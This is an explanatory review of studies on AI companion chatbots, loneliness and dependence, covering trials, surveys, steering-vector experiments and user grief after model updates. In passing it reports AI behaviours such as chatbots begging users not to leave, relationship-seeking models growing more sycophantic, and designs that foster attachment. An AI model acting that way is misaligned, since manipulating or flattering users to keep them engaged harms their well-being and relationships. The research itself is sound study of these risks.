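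If a researcher surveyed Ruth tomorrow, she would say that she felt lonely and talked to an AI every night. The researcher might conclude that the AI had made her lonely, but the quarrel came first, and loneliness is part of the reason she opens the app. This is called reverse causation, because the supposed effect is really a cause. A third event can also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. For example, someone whose partner dies may become lonely and download a companion app in the same month. For these reasons, chatbots can look harmful in a survey even if they have no effect or help a little.

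The main kinds of study deal with these problems in different ways:

- A single survey shows who uses chatbots and what for, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot came first.
- Repeated surveys of the same people show whether someone's chatbot use rises before their loneliness does. A breakup between two surveys could still raise both.
- A quasi-experiment compares users with similar people who didn't use the product, before and after the users took it up. Anything else that changed in the users' lives at that moment can mislead it.
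- A trial that gives people a chatbot by chance avoids these problems, but it mostly shows what happens to people who hadn't gone looking for one.
- A deactivation trial pays some existing users to stop. It shows what AI was doing in the lives of people who were used to it, but stopping may not undo what starting did. A friend who drifted away over a year won't necessarily come back in a fortnight.

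### Trials that gave people a chatbot

The most encouraging results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas, who also led the farewell study, and a different group of colleagues. It found that using an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a week-long study described in a 2024 version of the paper, people rated their loneliness before and after each day's chat. Loneliness was about 7.6 points lower afterwards, from a starting average of 36.6, a bigger drop than people had expected.

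Loneliness also fell from day to day, but it fell in the control group too. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins themselves may have felt caring. The study is good evidence that a chat brings relief, although participants rated their loneliness just before and just after chatting and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. It is much weaker evidence that the relief builds up over time.

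In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Dunn and colleagues tested whether comfort in the moment leaves people better off later. Every day for two weeks, some of the 296 first-semester university students in the study texted another first-year student they didn't know, others messaged a chatbot named Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. According to Gizmodo, students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with their peer or Sam.

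Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. Yet UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. This is the most direct evidence we have that people can feel better in the moment without being better off later.

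A lack of sympathy probably doesn't explain the result, because Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li thinks that giving support may be what makes people feel they matter. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Students may also have felt less lonely simply because they might see a fellow student again in a lecture. The researchers point out that Sam did no measurable harm and that isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might benefit more than students, who have many chances to meet others.

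OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a much larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

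On average, people in the trial ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less, with a coefficient of −0.02 for each. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But although the trial was randomised, they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more rather than the other way round.

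The comparison between versions is more useful for judging comfort design. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04. But text was the most openly sympathetic version, with empathetic replies 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. If sympathetic wording were what reduced loneliness, text should have done best. The adjustment makes this result less certain, because the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the versions changed can introduce bias.

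Personal conversations also left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, by 0.03. Talking about their lives may have reminded people of what was missing. All these differences are tiny compared with how much people already differed when the study began, and their initial loneliness was by far the best predictor of how lonely they were at the end.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the AI-free group that the bigger trial lacked. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups didn't differ in loneliness, in social health (how satisfied people were with their relationships and daily lives) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

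The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it probably could not have detected a difference smaller than almost half a standard deviation. It is therefore good evidence against a large effect in either direction, but not against a small one.

After one week and again after two, Replika users in the same study reported a stronger wish for company and support than the people playing word games, but the difference had gone by day 21. This temporary difference is surprising given Zohar and colleagues' fear that an AI companion will ease the wish for company that leads people to seek out their friends. However, nobody recorded whether the stronger wish led anyone to contact a friend.

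Replika was also less habit-forming than the word games. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of those who answered in the games group had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. Most people given a companion by a researcher seem able to do without it, but that may not be true of people who sought one out.

People who saw Replika as more human-like believed it had helped their relationships more, but they did not score better on social health. A study that relied on users' own accounts might have been more favourable. In a four-week trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users, and also found no lasting benefit to users' health.

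### A trial that took AI away

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had them give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the common assistants. People in the 14-day group could earn $80 for complying.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met people in person more often and felt they had more support. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a further survey. But giving up AI didn't improve people's mood or wider well-being.

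Few of these people had been using AI for comfort. Work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues. An assistant spares people the small effort and awkwardness of asking somebody, but asking apparently also gave them some company. This is the best experimental support so far for the view that making tasks easier can reduce people's contact with each other, and it comes from ordinary convenience rather than warm wording.

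The result is still tentative. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up for two weeks may be inclined to report that it helped. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the others, although estimates adjusted for this difference were similar.

How heavily people used AI each day made no difference to how much they gained from stopping. If AI had been taking the place of other people, the heaviest users should have gained most. People who had held an account for longer did gain more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become part of these users' routines, which is possible, but they didn't test it.

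### People who chose their companions

We can't learn much from the trials about people who went to a companion app for company and stayed for a year. We have to rely on observational studies for that group, and most of those results look less favorable to chatbots than the trial results do.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI for *The Rise of AI Companions*. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using it scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used it more intensively or confided in it more. Across all users, though, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so heavy use alone doesn't show who is struggling.

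Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to an AI companion, see even less of others and become lonelier. One of the researchers calls such companions a "social snack". The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show such a circle. It found that users with smaller social networks were more likely to want companionship, as we would expect if loneliness leads to chatbot use. It found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed the link between a small network and low well-being.

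In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. But when they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected.

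Folk and Dunn found signs of reverse causation. They also found signs of harm, but only on one of two measures. That measure was a single question, which is noisy but may pick up changes in feeling that a more stable measure misses within a year. The researchers kept track of events such as breakups and house moves, which removes some rival explanations. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The news coverage was less careful. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) says the answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely is "a pretty clear no".

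Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. After the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use, they found no direct link between how much people had used the app at the start and their well-being a year later. There was an indirect link, as people who used the app heavily at the start tended to still use it heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

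This fits the fear that AI companions displace friends, but the researchers measured current use, time with people and current well-being all in the second survey. Someone who became depressed over the winter might have stopped going out and started chatting with one more, which would produce the same pattern. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mainly because they had left the recruitment website.

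Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts rather than surveying people. They collected posts by users who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep", covering the year before and the year after each user first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with three groups who had similar posting habits and similar earlier signs of distress: users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and people who hadn't posted about AI. They then used software to estimate how many posts sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal.

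All three signs increased more among the Replika users than in any of the comparison groups. The reported differences in lonely language between users and comparison groups range from 63% to 106%, but lonely posts were rare, and the extra increase was around half a percentage point in the analysis of changes over time.

Matching on earlier posts can't account for something that happened just before a person joined the forum. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, one of whom had lost a partner and made a chatbot character into a girlfriend because it was positive in the way the partner had been. If this person had been in the Reddit data, their grief would have shown up as a change that came after they started using the chatbot. People may also write more about loneliness because they have joined a forum where others discuss it. The rise in suicidal language is serious enough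 to need follow-up, but we can't tell from this study whether Replika caused it.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines do, because they compared different things over different periods.

| Study | Length | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Single sessions and one week | Talking to a person, among other things | Less lonely straight after a chat |
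| Li, Dunn and colleagues | 2 weeks | A journal, or texting a student | Same as a journal, worse than a student |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks, plus 2 of follow-up | One day without AI | Slightly less lonely without AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Very small differences |
| Folk and Dunn | 1 year | The same people earlier | Lonelier on one measure of two |
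| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | 1 year | Other Character.AI users | Slightly lower well-being, by an indirect route |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 year before and 1 after | Matched Reddit users | More lonely language |

The benefits in the table seem to appear within minutes, disappear within weeks and turn into harm within a year, but the study methods also change with the length of the study. No trial lasted more than about a month, and every year-long study is observational. We therefore can't tell whether a year of use is bad for people or whether year-long studies are more exposed to reverse causation.

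What Sam is compared with matters just as much. Sam looks useless compared with another student, but no worse than a journal. For someone housebound who has nobody to text, the journal may be the fairer comparison. Ruth has a friend, a sister and other people she could ring, so the student is closer to what she would give up.

Who the users are and what they want also matters. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and found that a small number of people had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Average results for ordinary users are therefore a poor guide to this group. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who were lonelier at the start tended to finish worse off, whereas Guingrich and Graziano found that psychologically vulnerable people were no more likely than others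 to report an effect on their relationships. However, only 31 of the Replika users in their trial counted as vulnerable, which is too few to settle the question.

Mood and loneliness don't always change together. Talking to Sam improved students' mood but didn't make them less lonely, while people who gave up AI became less lonely with no improvement in mood. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) also describes research published in *Psychology & Marketing* suggesting that companions can help users' mental health while harming their relationships. If so, a defender of companions who measures mood and a critic who measures social contact could both be right about the same person.

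### How large the effects are

A difference of 0.10 standard deviations, as in the deactivation trial, is hard to notice in any one person. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The indirect effects in the year-long Character.AI study are smaller still, at 0.02 to 0.03.

The gap in well-being between Character.AI users who mainly wanted companionship and other users is much larger, at half a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the companionship user would have lower well-being about 63 times in 100. But this result is also the most open to reverse causation, and we don't know how much of the gap existed before people downloaded the app.

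The trials so far give no sign that chatbots greatly change how lonely the average person is within a month. They can't rule out large effects on a few people, because large increases and decreases in loneliness can cancel out in an average.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would recruit adults who already want emotional support from an AI, including many who rarely see anyone, and follow them for a year. Researchers would assign them at random to four groups:

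- The first would get a warm assistant that remembered them and was always available.
- The second would get an equally capable assistant with a plain manner and no memory of personal matters.
- The third would exchange texts every day with another participant.
- The fourth would get no new service until the year was over.

Comparing the first two groups would show what comfort adds to a useful assistant. Comparisons with the other two would show whether the assistant does people more good than a human stranger or whatever they would have done anyway. Researchers couldn't stop people from using other chatbots, so they would have to record how much each person used them.

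Participants would rate their mood after some conversations, and every few months researchers would measure loneliness, well-being and time spent with others. Friends or relatives who agreed to take part could report how often they had heard from the participant, since users may misjudge how much they benefit. Everyone would answer again three months after losing access.

Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to companions is neither practical nor ethical, because people adopt them for personal reasons. The shorter trials show that random assignment is practical for a month. A year-long trial could instead offer free access to people chosen at random and let them decide whether to use it. Researchers would then compare everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. This would respect people's choices but need more participants, because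 some wouldn't take up the offer.

The trial would need about 8,000 people, split into four groups of 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,600 people in each, and a fifth might drop out. The OpenAI and MIT trial had 981 people across nine groups. Finding out whether isolated people respond differently would take even more participants, so the researchers should deliberately recruit many people who are isolated.

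If comfort does people lasting good, the first group should end the year less lonely than the second and fourth, and should see at least as much of other people. If the critics are right, people in the first group should feel better after each conversation but be lonelier by the end of the year and call friends less. The trial might also find that the warm assistant helps people who have nobody to call and harms those who do, like Ruth. The average effect across the group could then be close to zero, and a company that looked only at the average would conclude that its product was harmless.

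## When does reliance become unhealthy dependence?

A product that is harmless on average could still have a few users who can't stop using it even though it no longer does them any good. To find them, researchers have to distinguish dependence from ordinary reliance. People regularly rely on glasses, heart medication and close friends, often for decades. They would be upset to lose any of these, but nobody thinks they have a problem.

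Harm from giving something up doesn't prove that relying on it was unhealthy. A short-sighted person who gives up glasses may walk into a door, but they see no worse than they did before they had them. Someone who has let an assistant write every email for two years may write worse than when they started, in which case the reliance itself has done damage.

### Five possible tests

Researchers have proposed several signs that reliance has gone wrong. Each of them also fits some reliance that is harmless.

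| Test | What it would look like for Ruth | Harmless behaviour that also fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | She means to stop at midnight and is still typing at two | Staying up too late with a good novel |
| Displacement of other goods | She turns down dinner with her sister to go over the quarrel again | A new parent seeing less of friends |
| Lost ability | She can no longer write a difficult message by herself | Forgetting phone numbers because the phone stores them |
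| Distress on withdrawal | She is miserable when the service is down | Missing a friend who has moved abroad |
| Wanting it more while liking it less | The chats bore her, but the urge to open the app gets stronger | A long marriage in which the excitement fades and the bond deepens |

How much someone uses a chatbot doesn't by itself show whether their dependence is unhealthy. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often when one casually enjoys it and the other needs it to cope.

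Distress on withdrawal is the weakest test by itself, because we are distressed to lose almost anything we value. Displacement and lost ability come closer to measuring harm, but someone has to judge whether the thing lost was worth keeping. Loss of control depends less on that judgment because it compares what people do with what they had decided to do, so defenders of adult choice can accept it. But a person can repeatedly lose control of something trivial, so clinicians also look for damage. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes problematic use as losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real harm.

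The last test comes from addiction research, which separates liking (the pleasure something gives) from wanting (the drive to seek it out). The two usually rise and fall together, but addiction can separate them, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they stopped enjoying long ago.

### Turning one trait up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that seeks a relationship can cause liking and wanting to diverge. They used a steering vector to create versions of one model that differed in this trait and as little else as possible.

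A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. This changes the activations from a to a + λv, where v is the vector and λ is a multiplier. When λ is zero, the model behaves as usual. It shows more of the trait being steered when λ is positive and less when λ is negative.

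To find the vector v, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of possible replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship, for instance by claiming feelings or taking a personal interest in the user, and the other was formal and functional. They adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made formal, functional ones more likely.

Researchers could also instruct a model to be friendly, but users can override that instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner mid-conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

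The dial did affect one other trait, sycophancy. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trials used. Some of the effects on people may therefore come from the model agreeing with them more, rather than from its relationship-seeking.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a steered version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which of five settings they got, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, whether they discussed their own lives or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

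The table compares the relationship-seeking settings (λ above zero) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial. The differences are in points out of 100.

| What people reported | Average difference | Change over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2, no real difference | Little change |
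| Positive mood after a chat | +2.5 | Benefit faded |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness that the week's chats had finished | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for intentions at the start |

The relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement shrank as people tired of them and came to like the colder models more. This is a problem for companies that train models on ratings of single conversations, because those ratings capture the appeal of relationship-seeking models when it is strongest.

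After four weeks, the relationship-seeking settings had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). People who had discussed their own lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who had argued about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the political conversations improved emotional health somewhat and the personal ones did not harm it. This explanation is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

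Giving the model memory did not affect how much people liked it or their health, and mostly did not affect their attachment to it. Critics who think memory keeps people coming back might have expected an effect, but a month of short chats gives a model little to remember. People thought relationship-seeking models were more personalised even when the models had no memory.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 rather than at the strongest setting, and people liked the most effusive model less. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched Llama at λ = 0.28. So ordinary assistants were moving towards the setting at which people became most attached. That trend may not have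 continued, since GPT-5 reportedly seemed colder than the model it replaced.

### Wanting more and liking less

For each person in the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues then estimated separately whether liking (how likeable and engaging the AI seemed) and wanting rose or fell. They measured wanting by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's chats were over.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
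| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23% who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That share covers everyone in the trial, including people who had the coldest models. Compared with relationship-avoiding models, relationship-seeking models had one extra case for every 23 people, an increase of about 4 percentage points. (The two 23s are a coincidence.) The increase was about 9 points, or one extra case for every 11 people, when the researchers compared relationship-seeking models used for personal talks with relationship-avoiding models used for political ones.

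I trust the comparisons between groups more than the 23%. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, along with the £12 an hour the researchers were paying them. That could make wanting seem to grow in people whose need for the AI hadn't increased. The classification also depended only on the direction of change, so a tiny rise in sadness and a tiny fall in liking were enough to put someone in the worrying group. But everyone faced the same ending and received the same pay, so neither can easily explain why relationship-seeking models produced more cases.

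The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which suggests that politeness wasn't the only reason. However, relationship-seeking models didn't get significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones.

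It isn't clear how far these results apply to Ruth. Llama-3.1-70B is an open model from 2024 and far smaller than the leading models. Participants had short chats at the researchers' request, often on topics they might never have raised with an AI, whereas Ruth chose her assistant and talks to it for as long as she likes.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, participants' perceptions of the chatbot were converging with their perceptions of their own companions. Short sessions with an unfamiliar chatbot may therefore reveal something about real relationships with AI companions, at least among people who already have one.

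Wanting something more while liking it less is also only a pattern of behaviour, and no clinician would diagnose an addiction from it. Kirk and colleagues measured distress directly and found no loss of social health, but they didn't test whether people lost control of their use or lost any ability. They note two differences from addiction. A larger dose usually makes a drug more addictive, but the strongest setting put people off. Severe addiction also damages people's lives, while four weeks of chats did no measurable harm. They think heavy phone use, which can take time away from sleep, exercise and friends, may be a better comparison.

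### Is it attachment or addiction?

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues were more sceptical in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They examined what researchers had measured in work on attachment, dependence or addiction. According to Dolan, they found that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

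In psychology, attachment means more than fondness. A person with a stable attachment to someone:

- wants to stay close to them;
- turns to them in distress (a "safe haven");
- draws on them for the confidence to go out and do things (a "secure base");
- is distressed by separation.

A child who plays happily across the room but runs back to a parent after a fall shows several of these at once. Chatting with Replika every evening is evidence of at most the first, unless we know more about why the person does it.

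The review's conclusion is based on only 12 studies, two of them preprints, and they include research on robots as well as chatbots. The records of the original search hadn't survived, so the team rechecked each study, which led them to drop two and add one. They don't present the set as complete. The lack of proof in these studies is a good reason not to call somebody an addict, but it isn't evidence that nobody is addicted.

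De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment. The evidence is uneven:

- For closeness, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked.
- For the safe haven, there is the relief from loneliness that people report after a chat.
- For distress at separation, there is the reaction to app updates.
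- For the secure base, there is little more than a six-week study in which students with a well-being app felt more connected to their university. De Freitas admits that this part of the case is the most tentative.

The secure base is also the sign that would matter most for Ruth. The assistant would be doing what a good attachment figure does if talking to it gave her the courage to ring her friend, but it would be only a safe haven if it comforted her every night and she never rang. The two papers agree more than they seem to, since neither treats attachment as a disorder and De Freitas says it can be good for people. They disagree mostly about how much evidence is needed to call something attachment.

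Other researchers are more willing to talk about addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could also make psychosis more likely in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations, so the proposal is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

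Questionnaires haven't settled when reliance becomes unhealthy because they mix different things together. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that many "AI dependence" scales use questions from research on social media or smartphones. Such a scale may not distinguish someone who needs a chatbot for comfort from someone who needs it to finish a spreadsheet. Other scales measure strong emotional bonds but no signs of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research in which people feel "incomplete" when they can't use AI, but people might say the same about being without any tool they use for work.

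### Grief when a companion changes

The best evidence of distress outside the laboratory comes from cases where companies changed their products. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions. Companions that had always joined in now said "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

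De Freitas and colleagues later compared this with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5, which had set off the #keep4o protests. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes the results. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update:

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
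| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Share of attachment-related loss posts that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The earlier paper's theory is that people recognise someone as the same person mainly by their character, so a companion that suddenly turns cold can seem to have died and been replaced by a stranger.

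Much of the rise in negative posts could be ordinary annoyance, since Replika had removed a feature people were paying for. To separate grief from annoyance, De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app, car or game character. But they expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more.

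These users probably had unusually strong bonds, because the researchers recruited the 101 people in their survey on closeness from Reddit forums about Replika, where the most devoted users are likely to gather. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions felt less close to the assistant than to anyone in their lives. Ruth uses a general assistant as a confidant, so she could resemble either group.

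*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the reactions to Replika's change with withdrawal from an addiction, though it notes that the reactions may not be clinically diagnosable. Grief seems at least as good a description. People whose spouses die are also distressed, and we don't treat their distress as evidence of addiction. The posts show that some people had a strong bond with the software, but not whether that bond had been good for them before the change.

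They do show that it made people vulnerable, the risk De Freitas emphasises. A company can hurt thousands of people in an afternoon by changing a model, perhaps for good reasons, and it usually does little to reduce the harm. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) observes that users get no closure when a companion ends. It suggests designing companions to teach social skills that people keep after the software is gone.

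De Freitas also suggests that someone might stay with a companion they no longer enjoy because some apps act as if they need the user. Leaving then means abandoning somebody who seems to be suffering, as well as giving up a source of comfort. The evidence so far is mixed. In the farewell experiments, guilt didn't explain why people stayed to answer a chatbot that begged them not to go. But they had used it for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts that such appeals work better on people who are already attached.

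### People who say they can't stop

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or feared they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, and traced the reported addiction partly to how easily a chatbot grants almost any request.

Neuroscience News reports that the posts fell into three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to the chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless rounds of questions and answers. People described thinking about the chatbot constantly, becoming anxious when they tried to quit, and neglecting their work, studies or relationships. These accounts of losing control and neglecting other parts of life are better evidence of unhealthy dependence than grief is. The question-and-answer pattern also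 suggests that a product can be hard to stop using even if it isn't warm.

The researchers chose these posts because their writers were worried about addiction, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Most people may be able to stop easily. In one trial, people given Replika stopped using it sooner than people given word games stopped playing them.

A larger study shows how easily researchers can mistake comfort for dependence. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two forums, one about chatbot addiction and one about the dangers of AI, and used language models to sort posts by theme. About 15% of the posts in their breakdown were about addiction, dependency or the displacement of relationships, and another 13% were about relapse, recovery and support. But their examples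 of the addiction theme include the remark "it felt comforting" and a user wondering whether chatbots help or make things worse over time, neither of which shows that the writer had lost control.

Surveys have the opposite weakness. Researchers can ask users about symptoms directly, but can't tell from the answers what caused them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms, though either could have led to the other.

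### How common is it?

In the survey that Kirk and colleagues gave before their four-week trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and general assistants such as ChatGPT were much more popular for this than companion apps. These figures measure how many people rely on AI for comfort, at least occasionally, but not how many are dependent on it.

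AI companies can search for signs of dependence among all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. It was looking for people who seemed attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. The 0.15% came to more than a million people. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how they are measured can change the figures considerably.

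In January 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It was mainly about conversations that could disempower people by leaving them with false beliefs or value judgements that aren't really theirs, or by leading them to act against their own values. Severe attachment appeared in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe reliance or dependency in about one in 2,500. Both made disempowerment more likely. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others.

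OpenAI's 0.15% and the 23% in the trial by Kirk and colleagues differ so much because they measure different things. The trial counted people whose feelings had shifted even slightly in a certain direction, while OpenAI counted people whose messages showed signs of dependence within a week. Ruth might be counted in the trial's figure but not in OpenAI's, because she could be dependent without sounding desperate in her messages. The evidence might be a phone call she hadn't made, which no company can see.

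### A measure that could settle the dispute

Researchers could measure dependence better by comparing people's use with their own intentions and then seeing what happens when they stop. They would recruit people who had confided in an assistant or companion for at least six months, whether or not those people were worried about their use. At a calm moment, each person would say how much they wanted to use it over the next month and for what. With permission, the researchers would compare these answers with the app's records. Someone who chatted for two hours a night because they wanted to would show no loss of control, but there would be considerable loss of control if they kept meaning to stop at midnight and didn't.

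The following month, chance would decide who kept the product, who got an equally capable assistant with a plain manner and no shared history, and who went without AI. Researchers would ask about distress every day, and would also record sleep, contact with friends and how well people handled a difficult message by themselves. The results could point in several directions:

- If distress faded within a week or two and people slept better or saw more of their friends, the product had probably been doing them harm.
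- If distress lasted and nothing else improved, they had probably lost something useful, like the person without glasses.
- If only the people without AI struggled, they had relied on its practical help. If those with the plain assistant struggled as well, they had missed the warmth or the shared history.

Detecting whether people had lost abilities would take longer, because researchers would have to test them before they first used an assistant and again a year or two later. Researchers would also have to leave out anyone in crisis and return the assistant to anyone who asked for it. If Ruth asked for hers back on the third night and was glad the next morning, she might simply have missed it. The case for calling it dependence would be much stronger if she regretted asking but did the same thing the following week.

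## Ways to weigh benefit and harm from the same design choice

A company that could measure dependence perfectly would still have to decide how to weigh it against the product's benefits. Suppose it learned that a warm tone helps nine users in ten to sleep and leaves the tenth unable to stop typing. Making the assistant colder would protect the tenth user but take away something that helps the other nine. A reply can also both help and harm the same person. It may let Ruth sleep tonight and also be one reason she still hasn't rung her friend by spring.

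Designers can rarely single out a harmful feature to remove, because the same feature affects people differently. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found 27 instances in which treating the AI as a genuine companion occurred alongside some harm. The harm was negative emotion in 13 of them, dependency in five and distress in four. The mix depended on the person, their circumstances and their relationship with the AI.

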